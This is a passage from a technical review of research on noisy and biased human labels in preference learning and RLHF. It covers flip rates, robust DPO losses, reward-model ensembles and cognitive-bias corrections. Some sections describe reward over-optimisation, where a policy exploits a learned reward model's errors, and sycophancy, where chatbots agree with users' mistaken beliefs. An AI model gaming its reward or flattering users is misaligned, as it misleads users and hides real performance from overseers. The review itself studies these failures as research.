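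Choosing labellers by their estimated β introduces another error, because the learner will tend to overestimate the β of whoever has the highest estimate. Suppose 20 labellers all have β = 1, and each answers 100 calibration questions with a gap of 1. Their estimates will vary by chance, and the highest will average about 1.4. For a Bayesian learner with a fixed reward scale, overestimating β is usually more harmful than underestimating it. Continuing to update β as the answers come in would reduce the problem. Freedman and colleagues note that their planner could do this, but it would make an already difficult planning problem larger.

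The assumption that everyone shares one reward function matters more when the learner chooses which labellers to ask. If people have different tastes in restaurants, asking one person most of the questions produces recommendations that suit that person. And if the learner assigns a low β to a labeller whose taste is only unusual, it will rarely ask that labeller anything, so it won't collect the answers that could correct the estimate. Asking every labeller an occasional question would give it a chance to detect the error.

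## What language-model experiments show about labeller noise

Most language-model experiments on labeller reliability vary the noise rate instead of β. Researchers make a chosen share of the labels wrong, train a model on the full set, and measure how much worse it performs. Models usually tolerate moderate noise, but studies disagree about how much performance drops at higher rates and which remedies help.

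### The 2024 noise curves

Gao and colleagues built their simulated labellers, calibrated to exact noise rates, to test how labeller noise affects language-model training. They trained T5-Large, a model with 770 million parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and to reply in dialogues. The model generated eight answers to each prompt. The team paired these at random, and a simulated labeller compared each pair. They then trained the model on these labels with DPO and used the 11-billion-parameter gold reward model to measure how often its answers beat the starting model's.

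Below 30% noise, adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, but a model trained on completely random labels lost to the starting model more often than it won.

Random, Boltzmann and Gaussian errors did similar harm at equal noise rates. This is a little surprising, because random flips reverse easy comparisons as often as hard ones and so train the model on larger mistakes. The win rate may hide the difference, since it counts a narrow win the same as a wide one.

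### Why the damage accelerates

Random flips weaken the evidence for the better option without reversing it. Suppose a labeller prefers A to B 73% of the time and someone then flips 20% of the labels at random. A still wins 64% of the comparisons, so a learner with unlimited data would still rank A first. Flips at a rate ε multiply A's margin above 50% by 1 − 2ε, so the margin reaches zero only when ε is 50%.

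With limited data, a smaller lead takes more comparisons to detect. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) shows that a version of DPO corrected for flipped labels needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as ordinary DPO needs with clean labels, where ε is the probability that a label is flipped.

| Flip rate | Comparisons needed, relative to clean labels | Clean equivalent of 100,000 labels |
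|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times | 64,000 |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 36,000 |
| 30% | 6.3 times | 16,000 |
| 40% | 25 times | 4,000 |
| 45% | 100 times | 1,000 |

Raising the flip rate from 10% to 20% removes less than half of the data's remaining value, while raising it from 40% to 45% removes three-quarters. The formula is only a rough guide because it comes from an upper bound on the error, but it matches the shape of the 2024 curves. It may also explain why training can work at 45% noise if the dataset is large enough.

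### Reward models trained on noisy labels

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of their 2024 paper, varied β itself. They used answers from Gemma and Llama models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. A simulated labeller compared 40,000 pairs of answers at each of six values of β between 0.5 and 10, which gave noise rates from 38% down to 5%. The reward model trained on each set of comparisons then picked the best of 500 answers to each test prompt, and a gold reward model scored its choice.

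The team compared two training objectives. The usual Bradley-Terry objective fits the difference between two answers' rewards. The alternative trains a classifier on individual answers to predict whether each one won, and uses the log-odds of winning as the reward. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. At higher noise rates, the classifiers' performance fell less than Bradley-Terry's.

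Sun and colleagues point out that picking the best of 500 answers requires only ranking them in the right order. The classifiers' advantage might not carry over to training with a penalty, which also depends on the sizes of the gaps between the answers' scores. The reward models in these experiments were small networks or decision trees that took a language model's numerical summary of each answer as input, whereas most developers retrain a whole language model.

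At β = 1, comparing answers to two different prompts also produced better reward models than comparing answers to the same prompt, especially when the answers to one prompt were similar in quality. This is probably partly because answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so the labeller makes fewer mistakes. But people might find it much harder to compare answers to unrelated questions, and a simulation with a fixed β doesn't account for this.

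Label noise can be hard to detect from a reward model's accuracy. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found accuracy fairly robust to flipped labels on four public datasets, even as the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, flipped up to half the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of comparisons between chatbot replies. At a 10% flip rate, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. The average reward gap between preferred and rejected answers halved at a flip rate of 16% for a model with 86 million parameters, and at 33% for one with 2 billion.

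The Boltzmann formula predicts much of the reduction in the reward gap, which Wu treats as lost signal. If labellers prefer one answer 95% of the time, the gap at β = 1 is 2.9. Flipping 15% of the labels reduces the preference to 81.5% and the gap to 1.5. Very small gaps shrink by only 30%, so the flips also make strong preferences look more like mild ones, but they don't change the order of the answers.

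Wu also tried flipping the labels on only the 30% of comparisons with the smallest gaps, or only the 30% with the largest. Flipping the smallest-gap comparisons nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the largest-gap ones left it largely intact. The opposite happens in a simple model where the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gaps are normally distributed and the other labels are correct. In that model, flipping the largest-gap 30% makes the learner prefer the worse option, and flipping the smallest-gap 30% hardly matters. Wu's result may therefore depend on how neural networks fit such data, or on how well the measured gaps matched the true ones.

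Reversing every label in a group of close comparisons is much harsher than Boltzmann noise, so the result of doing so doesn't contradict the finding that Boltzmann and random errors do similar harm.

### Noise and over-optimisation

Over-optimisation happens when a system keeps raising its score on a learned reward model while the true reward stops rising and then falls. Noisy labels give the reward model more errors for the system to exploit.

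Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, studied overoptimisation with and without 25% of the labels flipped, a rate they chose to match human disagreement. Their policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels and the final scores. They optimised the policy's answers with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers (up to 12,500 here) and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, and with PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm also used for InstructGPT.

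The proposed remedy was an ensemble of five reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds. The team tried three ways to combine their scores:

- the average
- the lowest score
- the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

In best-of-n sampling with reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with a single reward model. With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to over-optimisation, because one model that badly overrates an answer can pull the average up. The other two methods of combining the scores avoided over-optimisation.

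In PPO training with noisy labels, the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model could also prevent over-optimisation. But used alone, it had to be 20 times as strong as when combined with the lowest-score or disagreement method, and at that strength it noticeably reduced performance. Gao and colleagues found that strengthening DPO's version of this penalty didn't reduce the harm from noise and sometimes increased it. More dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, made results significantly worse.

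When all five models in an ensemble are trained on the same dataset, wrong labels can lead them all to make the same mistake. Their outputs then won't differ on it, so a penalty for disagreement won't help.

The learned reward score does not reveal these failures. In Wu's best-of-64 test, a reward model trained with half its labels flipped selected answers that scored no better than randomly chosen ones under a reward model trained on the original labels. Yet its own scores for the selected answers kept rising as the number of candidates grew. Even if the scores were random numbers, the highest of 64 would usually be well above the average.

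### Filtering and relabelling

Confidence filtering was the remedy that worked for Gao and colleagues. They used the Boltzmann formula at β = 1 to turn the gold reward gap for each comparison into a probability, and kept only comparisons where the better answer's probability exceeded a threshold. A threshold of 0.8, which keeps only gaps above about 1.4, removed more than half the data but improved results at every noise rate for both Boltzmann and Gaussian errors. A threshold of 0.99, which keeps only gaps above 4.6, made results worse because it left too little data.

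Filtering works here because these errors cluster on close comparisons. For the summary labeller with a 20% noise rate, even a comparison just above the 0.8 threshold has only an 18% chance of a wrong label. Random flips are equally likely on any comparison, so the filter removes correct and wrong labels in the same proportion and the noise rate stays at 20%.

The filter fails against random flips because it uses only the size of the gap, not the label. Comparing the labels with the same gold model's scores would have revealed every flip. No developer has such a model, so even the successful results show only what an ideal filter could achieve. A reward model trained on the noisy labels would estimate the gaps less accurately and might assign large gaps to some pairs whose wrong labels it had learned.

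Two other papers flipped suspicious labels instead of deleting them. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) flipped the 20% of labels with the lowest estimated preference strength, which improved the reward model. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped labels that conflicted with a reward model's predictions. These made up 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR, the Reddit summary data. DPO on the modified datasets then improved the starting model more than DPO on the original ones. These gains suggest that flipping corrected more labels than it made wrong, though it may also have reversed labels that reflected unusual but consistent tastes.

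### Changing the loss

Other remedies keep all the data but change the penalty for each answer. Let L(A) be the usual penalty when the label says A is better, and L(B) the penalty if it had said B. When the label says A, label smoothing uses

(1 − ε) × L(A) + ε × L(B)

and the noise-corrected loss that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues propose, known as rDPO, uses

[(1 − ε) × L(A) − ε × L(B)] / (1 − 2ε)

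The subtraction makes the effect of the flips cancel out on average. Suppose A is the correct label, the flip rate is 20% and the learner scores A 1 point higher than B, so L(A) = 0.31 and L(B) = 1.31. The corrected penalty is −0.02 when the label is right and 1.65 when it is wrong. The average is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.31, the same penalty as with clean labels.

The next table shows the gap a learner would find with unlimited data if the true gap is 1, β = 1 and 20% of the labels are flipped.

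| Loss | Learned gap |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.57 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 20% | 0.34 |
| Noise-corrected, ε = 20% | 1.00 |
| Noise-corrected, ε = 30% | 1.71 |

Label smoothing discourages overconfidence, which can help when a model would otherwise memorise individual labels. It doesn't undo the flips, and it shrinks the learned gap further. The corrected loss recovers the true gap, but only if the assumed flip rate ε is correct. If the learner assumes 40% when the flip rate is 20%, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

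The theory behind the corrected loss assumes the flip rate is known, but public datasets don't provide it. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tried rates from 10% to 40% on Anthropic's data and chose 10% because it worked best. With that setting, Llama-2-7B's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, improved by 51% over its starting value, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for label smoothing.

Their most striking result comes from an easier test, in which GPT-2-large learned to write positive film reviews from data with 40% of the labels flipped. A sentiment classifier gave the reviews an average score of 0.99 with the corrected loss, the same as for DPO trained on clean labels. On the flipped data, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and label smoothing 0.83. The researchers had removed close comparisons beforehand and knew the exact flip rate, so the errors fitted the theory unusually well.

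The corrected penalty has a second weakness when each comparison has only one label. It has no lower limit, so a flexible model can keep reducing it by exaggerating every gap in the direction of its label, even when that label is flipped. The ordinary penalty levels off once the model agrees strongly with a label, but at ε = 20% the corrected penalty keeps falling by at least 0.33 for each extra unit of gap.

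*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) uses a loss whose values for the two possible labels always add up to a constant, such as the probability that the learner gives to the rejected option. Random label flips then shrink the differences in average loss between good and bad reward functions without changing which one is best, so the learner doesn't need to know the flip rate ε. However, the loss can recover only the order of the options, not the size of the gaps between them.

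*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a third approach. Apart from a constant, its loss is the ordinary log-likelihood for a Boltzmann-rational labeller whose answers are sometimes flipped. The 2017 backflip work similarly allowed for random answers.

Wang and colleagues prove that their loss still finds the right solution when the assumed flip rate is too high, which would remove the need to know the rate exactly. But the proof assumes that labellers always choose the better answer except when a label is flipped. For a Boltzmann-rational labeller with a true gap of 1 and no flips, assuming a 20% flip rate would double the learned gap, though the order of the answers would still be right.

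Both papers trained Llama-3.2-3B models on Anthropic's data with extra random flips. The table shows win rates in percent.

| Loss | 2025 paper: no added flips | 20% | 40% | 2026 paper: no added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 81.8 | 79.6 | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 |
| Label smoothing | 84.3 | 80.8 | 79.7 | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 84.4 | 81.6 | 79.7 | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 |
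| The paper's own loss | 85.8 | 84.4 | 82.1 | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 |

The 2025 figures are for the symmetric loss described above, and GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with a reference answer. In the 2026 paper, GPT-5 compared each answer with the starting model's answer, so the two sets of win rates aren't directly comparable.

Label smoothing barely helped in either paper. The corrected loss made no difference in the 2025 experiment, even though the researchers gave it the exact rate of added flips. It helped a great deal in the 2026 experiment, where the team searched for the best settings for each method. The judges and training details also differed, so the results don't show why the corrected loss helped in only one experiment.

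Some of the improvement in the 2026 paper comes from something other than correcting flips. On Reddit summaries with no added flips, DPO won 72.2% of the time and the new loss won 86.3%. IPO, an older alternative to DPO that does not correct for flips, won 86.5%.

Real errors are also more common on some comparisons than others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore lets the flip rate in the likelihood depend on the example. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) note that such rates generally can't be estimated from noisy labels alone, so they also use a small set of clean labels. Their method scores single answers instead of comparisons, but both need some trusted labels. A correction that assumes the wrong pattern of errors can make results worse. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), a noise-robust version of DPO did worse than ordinary DPO when at least 20% of the labels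 were flipped according to length.

### Whether the old curves still hold

The newer results support the gently sloping part of the 2024 curves. In the table above and the 2026 paper's other tests with added flips, flipping 20% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate by 3 to 9 points, and flipping another 20% lowered it by a further 2 to 11 points. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) reports a similar loss of 8.7% on the AlpacaEval 2.0 chatbot benchmark at a 20% flip rate. These experiments stop at 40% added flips, so they don't directly retest the steep part of the curve between 40% and 50%.

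The flip rates also understate the total noise, because the original labels already contained human errors. If 25% of those labels were wrong, randomly flipping 20% and 40% of them would raise the noise rate to 35% and 45%. Based on the 2024 curves, an increase from 35% to 45% should cause a drop of well over 10 points, but DPO lost between 2 and 11. Larger models may tolerate noise better, but changes in the judge and the training method could also explain the difference.

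Nobody knows how many labels were wrong before researchers added noise. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of HH-RLHF labels are wrong. Adding 40% random flips would then leave 48% wrong, which is close to chance, yet the Llama model trained with DPO on data with that many flips still beat its starting model 70% of the time. Probably the estimate is too high for the data used in that experiment, or many of the "errors" are differences of opinion. Existing noise can also make a little added noise seem harmless. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) found that DPO sometimes improved as the researchers added noise, perhaps because the added noise stopped the model from fitting accidental patterns in labels that were already poor.

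Evidence from larger models is limited. Wang and colleagues trained two models with 8 billion parameters, but only on the original labels of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The corrected loss raised the win rate over DPO from 65.4% to 72.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 56.3% to 58.3% for Qwen-3-8B. Because they didn't flip any labels in these runs, the results can't show how performance changes as noise rises.

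Studies using problems with checkable answers have tested noise on models of this size, although they train on rewards for correct answers instead of comparisons. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of these studies, describes a theory in which equal error rates in both directions slow learning by the same factor of 1 − 2ε. In one experiment it covers, Qwen2.5-7B solved 72% of the problems in a mathematics test after training with rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% after clean training. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a flip rate of 30%, where the theory predicts only slower learning.

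*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels corrupted, so some of the improvement may have come from abilities the models already had. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) instead found measurable losses at noise rates of 20% to 30% and no safe level of noise. Because the results depend so much on the model and the training method, a developer can't use someone else's results to predict how much a given noise rate will reduce performance.

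## Labellers whose errors are systematic

Some questions lead most people to the same wrong answer. In a famous example, people read about Linda, a 31-year-old philosophy graduate who cares deeply about discrimination, and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Neither asking more people nor changing β corrects an error like this.

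### Why a single β can't overrule the majority

Suppose three in four labellers get the Linda question wrong. The learner will rank the wrong answer first for any positive β it assumes, and the value of β will change only the size of the inferred reward gap. A negative β would correct this ranking, but it would also reverse the ranking on every question that most labellers get right. Adding labellers makes a wrong majority more likely. If each labeller independently has a 75% chance of being wrong, the majority of 11 labellers is wrong 97% of the time.

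Correct answers to other questions can help offset systematic errors if all the answers depend on the same features. But when a bias affects many questions in the same way, it looks in the data like something people value.

Systematic labelling errors may cause sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) consider pairs of answers in which one agrees with the user's mistake and the other corrects it. They prove that, with unlimited data from labels that fit the Boltzmann formula, agreeing answers receive a higher average reward exactly when the log-odds of preferring them are positive on average.

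The average log-odds of preferring agreement can be negative even when a majority of labellers prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs. Suppose labellers compare an agreeing answer with a correction in each of ten pairs. They prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. The log-odds are 0.41 for each of the first nine pairs and −4.6 for the last, so the average is −0.09 and the corrections receive more reward overall.

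Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement by having several public ones score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30–40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set of candidates made the chatbot more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. This test doesn't show that labellers caused the problem, but Sharma and colleagues found in 2024 that people tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness.

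Shapira and colleagues also suggest that the bias may be worse when people label answers to their own prompts, as they did for PRISM, because they may believe the mistake in the prompt. They propose keeping β unchanged and subtracting a penalty from the reward of answers that endorse a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy, but they don't test it, and it requires a reliable detector of agreement.

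### Biases that resemble noise

Fitting β can help when a bias has some of the same effects as random error. Suppose a short-sighted labeller compares ten-step clips and gives each step's reward 0.9 times the weight of the previous step's. If clip A earns 1 on its last step and clip B earns nothing, the labeller perceives a gap of 0.39 instead of 1. As with B-Pref's discount, this has the same effect as a lower β, so fitting β corrects for it. But if B instead earns 0.5 on its first step, the labeller will usually prefer B even though A is better, and no positive β can correct for that.

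Ghosal and colleagues tested how far a fitted β can compensate for three biases in simulated demonstrators. The demonstrators followed the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, but misjudged how good each action was:

- Short-sighted demonstrators gave too little weight to later rewards.
- Demonstrators with an "extremal" bias paid too much attention to the highest reward along a path and too little to the total.
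- Optimists overestimated the chance of good outcomes. The same setting, when negative, produced pessimists.

One learner used the default β = 1, a second fitted β to feedback on known reward functions, and a third used the correct model of the bias. Fitting β reduced regret when the bias was short-sightedness or attention to extremes, but not when it was optimism. When demonstrators had both of the first two biases, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with the correct model. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the last two figures are not clearly different. In other cases, the correct model often did much better than the fitted β.

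Fitting β works only if the true reward function still explains the person's behaviour better than other reward functions do. Ghosal and colleagues tested this by comparing biased behaviour with what the Boltzmann formula predicts under many different reward functions. When the bias was strong optimism or pessimism, every reward function fitted about equally badly, so the learner had no basis for favouring the true one.

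The method also failed when the person was extremely short-sighted. The Boltzmann formula fitted that person's choices well, but it did so about equally well with every reward function. This is probably because such a person's choices are almost random, and when β is near 0 every reward function predicts random choices. A good fit therefore does not guarantee that the learner has found the right reward function.

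These results are mainly about demonstrations. For comparisons, the team tested only short-sightedness. Fitting β helped there too, but over a narrower range. Outside that range, even the learner with the correct model did poorly. The team expects a labeller's mistaken view of how the world works to matter less for comparisons, because the labeller can see how both paths turned out.

### What a learner can gain from a bias

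Optimists were the hardest people to learn from in that study, but a learner that knows about their optimism can learn the most from them. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated eight departures from perfect rationality, including Boltzmann noise, in 20 small random environments. The learner watched demonstrations and knew the type and strength of each bias. With each bias at the best strength tested, the learner learned more about the reward from seven of the eight than from perfectly rational behaviour, and it learned the most from optimism. The exception was a model of how people perceive gains and losses. Many other strengths made learning worse, so this result doesn't mean that biased people are generally more informative.

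A bias helps the learner when it makes behaviour depend more on the reward. In one simulation, a driver had to merge between two cars, and the learner considered four reward functions, which is two bits of uncertainty. The table shows how much the learner learned from drivers who planned different distances ahead.

| Steps planned ahead | Information gained (bits) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.81 |
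| 7 | 0.01 |

The drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four reward functions, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about which one they had. With a shorter horizon, drivers who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake the car in front, while the others merged. The learner could therefore infer how much a short-sighted driver valued speed.

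Chan, Critch and Dragan prove that in some environments, perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while some biased behaviour reveals it completely. They prove that behaviour with Boltzmann noise can also reveal the reward completely where rational behaviour reveals nothing, for much the same reason that an error-free labeller's choices don't reveal the size of a gap. Both proofs assume that the learner knows the person's whole policy, including the exact probability of each choice.

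A learner that wrongly assumes Boltzmann noise can do worse than one that ignores the demonstrations and keeps its prior. Suppose a small reward is nearby and a larger one is more than four steps away. Someone who looks only four steps ahead goes to the small reward because they don't notice the larger one. The learner infers that the small reward must be nearly as large as the distant one.

In this test the learner assumed β = 10, which would make it overconfident even without a bias. Some of the harm probably came from that high value, and a fitted β might have reduced it. In many cases the learner did better even with a model that specified the type of bias but not its strength, or that used the wrong form of short-sightedness. However, learning more from a biased person than from a rational one takes a precise model, which nobody has for real labellers.

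### Setting β for each answer

A learner that uses a single rationality parameter β can't correct for a biased majority, because it gives every answer to a question the same weight. If each answer has its own β, and the learner can fit any reward gap between the two options, it gives the higher reward to the option whose answers have the larger total β. With three wrong labels and one right one, the learner ranks the options correctly if the right label's β is more than three times that of each wrong label.

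Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β this way. A language model acts as a judge and estimates D, the probability that a labeller's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The learner then uses

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

Here θ is the value of D at which β is 0.5, and k controls how sharply β falls around that point. In the main experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, which makes the formula close to an on–off switch:

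| D | β |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.998 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.002 |

The judge assesses the chosen answer, so someone who gets the Linda question right keeps a high β. In a test on a small dataset, this formula led to 54.6% correct answers. A version based only on whether the question was likely to cause bias led to 9.4%, about the same as a fixed β of 1, because the majority still determines the result when β is lowered for every answer to a question.

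The main experiment used CogBias, a set of about 29,000 test questions covering 29 biases. Horter and colleagues kept two options for each question, the most biased one and the least biased one, which they treated as correct. They simulated four labels per question, three for the biased option and one for the correct option. The judge was Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, which compared the options in both orders to cancel any preference for the first. The team trained a reward model on the labels and used it to train Mistral-7B by reinforcement learning. They repeated the experiment on BRU, a set of 205 questions, with ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking as the judge.

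The table shows the percentage of correct answers on held-out questions.

| Model | CogBias | BRU |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | about 41 |
| Trained with a fixed or random β | about 1.7 | 9–10 |
| Trained with β set for each answer | 67.6 | 49.2 |

The team tried fixed β values of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, and none did noticeably better than the others. The collapse to 1.7% matches the majority rule's prediction for when every question has the same biased majority. Real labels would be less uniform, so a fixed β would probably do less damage.

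The method also raised Qwen3-8B's score on CogBias from 45.8% to 60.0%. The trained Mistral model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, hardly changed. The BRU result is weaker evidence because the test had only 21 questions, and the improvement over the untrained model wasn't statistically significant.

### How much of the gain comes from the judge

The experiments with other mixtures of labels suggest that the judge supplied nearly all the useful information. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers on CogBias.

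| Correct to biased labels | Fixed β of 1 | β set for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8 | 67.6 |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8 | 53.5 |

When each question has one label for each option, the labels cancel out and don't indicate which option is right. The model still reached 82.7%, close to the judge's accuracy of 82.2% on a separate set of pairs. Adding biased labels then lowered the model's accuracy below the judge's. The model would probably have done better if Horter and colleagues had trained it on the judge's choices instead of the simulated labels. They compared their method only with fixed and random values of β, so they didn't test this.

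Real labels may be more useful than these simulated ones, because people know things about their own preferences that a judge doesn't. The experiment can't show whether the method would keep that information while removing the bias.

Horter and colleagues' method also used several hundred correct answers, although, as they point out, they didn't train the judge on them. They annotated 20 examples of each bias, 580 in total, and used them to find biases for which the judge tended to pick the wrong option. They then reversed its scores for those biases, which would turn a judge that is right 20% of the time into one that is right 80% of the time. The 82.2% figure is for the corrected judge. They also chose θ and k to give the best accuracy on validation data.

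BRU needed no such correction, because ChatGPT identified the more biased option 98% of the time. The trained model still answered only about half the questions correctly, so an accurate judge isn't enough, at least with so few training questions.

On CogBias, the gain depended heavily on how well the judge recognised each bias. For the 21 biases on which it was more than 85% accurate, the trained model beat the fixed-β model by more than 80 points. For the four on which it was less than 55% accurate, the gain was at most 1 point. The fixed-β model was already wrong about 98% of the time, so a poor judge could hardly have made the results worse, though Horter and colleagues find it reassuring that it did not.

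They also added noise to the judge's scores until its accuracy fell to 57%. The average difference in β remained slightly larger on pairs it judged correctly than on pairs it got wrong. This is weak evidence of robustness, because they recalculated β without retraining the model. A slightly higher β for one correct label also isn't enough to outweigh three biased labels.

The method can still be useful. Horter and colleagues expect language models to be better at recognising a bias than at avoiding it, and their results fit that idea. The corrected judge was right 82% of the time, while a closely related model that answered the questions itself was right only 42% of the time. Training can therefore turn a model's ability to spot biases into better answers. In these experiments, though, adjusting β mostly passed on the judge's judgements.

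### The charge of paternalism

A system that gives less weight to people's choices because a language model classifies them as biased could be called paternalistic. Horter and colleagues raise this objection and reply that they reinterpret choices only in situations where decades of psychological experiments have shown that people reason badly. They add that mental shortcuts may help people who have to decide quickly, but that a language model shouldn't simply copy them, especially as its users may accept its answers without much questioning.

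This reply works well for the Linda question, where the labeller's answer breaks the laws of probability and they would probably admit the mistake after an explanation. It is weaker when no correct answer exists. Someone who wants to finish a course they no longer enjoy may be falling for the sunk-cost fallacy, or they may value finishing what they start. The judge would have to guess which, and a wrong guess would nearly erase a real preference. One safeguard would be to show labellers the judge's objection and let them decide whether to change their answer.

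### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

Sometimes a labeller looks irrational only because the learner is wrong about what they are judging. For video clips, the standard assumption is that people compare the total reward earned during each clip. In their 2022 paper, Knox and colleagues propose that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. They measure it by the clip's "regret", which here means how much the agent's actions cost compared with the best possible behaviour:

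regret = best total from the start − (reward in the clip + best total from the end)

This version of the formula applies when actions have predictable results. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, and two clips each show it taking two steps, starting five steps from the goal. In the first, the agent walks towards the goal and ends three steps from it, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In the second, it walks away and ends seven steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both clips earn −2, so a model based on total reward predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either clip, at any β. With regret in place of reward and β = 1, the Boltzmann formula predicts that people will prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

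The two models can also rank a pair of clips in opposite orders. Knox and colleagues describe one clip in which a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and another in which a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first has the higher total reward because the scrape is penalised. Most people would presumably prefer the second, and a learner that assumes they add up rewards would treat this sensible choice as a mistake. If it also fitted β, the choice would lower its estimate of how rational they are.

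To test the models on real people, the researchers taught participants the rewards in a delivery game as dollar amounts, then collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. The average log loss was 0.69 for random guessing, 0.62 for total reward and 0.57 for regret. The researchers fitted β separately for each model, so a wrong β can't explain the difference. Regret predicted people's answers better than total reward, but still left most of the variation unexplained.

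With enough comparisons, both models led to nearly optimal behaviour, but the regret model succeeded more often when there were fewer. The total-reward model also depended on a second batch of comparisons that the researchers had collected to help it. Without that batch, its policy did worse than choosing actions at random.

Regret also changes what a learner can find out from error-free answers. In the earlier gambling example, a labeller who compares outcomes gives the same answers whether the win is worth 9 or 11. A labeller who judges decisions by regret prefers the gamble to the safe action whenever the gamble is worth taking, even in a clip where it loses. The learner can therefore tell from these answers whether the agent should gamble, even if the labeller makes no random mistakes.

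*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why methods based on total reward work so well even if people actually judge decisions. If a learner treats regret-based answers as if they were based on total reward, it learns to score each action by how much worse it is than the best one available. The best action in every situation scores 0 and the others score less. An agent that maximises the total of these scores still behaves optimally, because the highest possible total is 0 and it reaches that by always taking the best action.

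The mistake becomes harmful when the learned scores contain errors. If the scores for the steps around a loop add up to slightly more than 0, an agent that treats the scores as rewards may repeat the loop forever instead of finishing its task. The 2023 paper therefore recommends taking the action with the highest score at each step, which also makes reinforcement learning unnecessary.

This view may also make better sense of how developers train chatbots. Standard methods score each reply as if the conversation ended there, even when it has many turns. If labellers already consider how a reply will affect the rest of the conversation, the score includes its future value, and the learner is right not to count later turns again. Ignoring those turns seems short-sighted if the score measures only the immediate reward.

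### Beliefs about what the agent can do

Under the regret model, people judge each action as if the agent will behave perfectly afterwards. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) replaces perfect behaviour with the behaviour the labeller expects from the agent. Its example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A labeller who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If the trained car drives slightly unsteadily, following that preference may send it over the edge.

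No value of β describes the problem in this example, because the labeller is neither careless nor mistaken about what they want. Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting loss in a simple case where the labels are error-free and the policy follows them all. If the labeller misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained agent loses at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, this limit is 100δ, because in the worst case the agent faces the same decision at every step.

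They also simulated labellers with wrong beliefs about how often an agent moved at random in a grid with a goal and a cliff. Each labeller assumed a particular probability of a random move. The table gives the trained agent's average total reward.

| Chance the labeller assumed | Actual chance 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.9 | 3.1 | −4.1 | −8.5 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 1.5 | −4.9 | −10.9 |
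| 30% | 1.7 | −0.9 | −3.7 | −8.2 |
| 50% | 3.5 | −0.3 | −4.1 | −7.4 |

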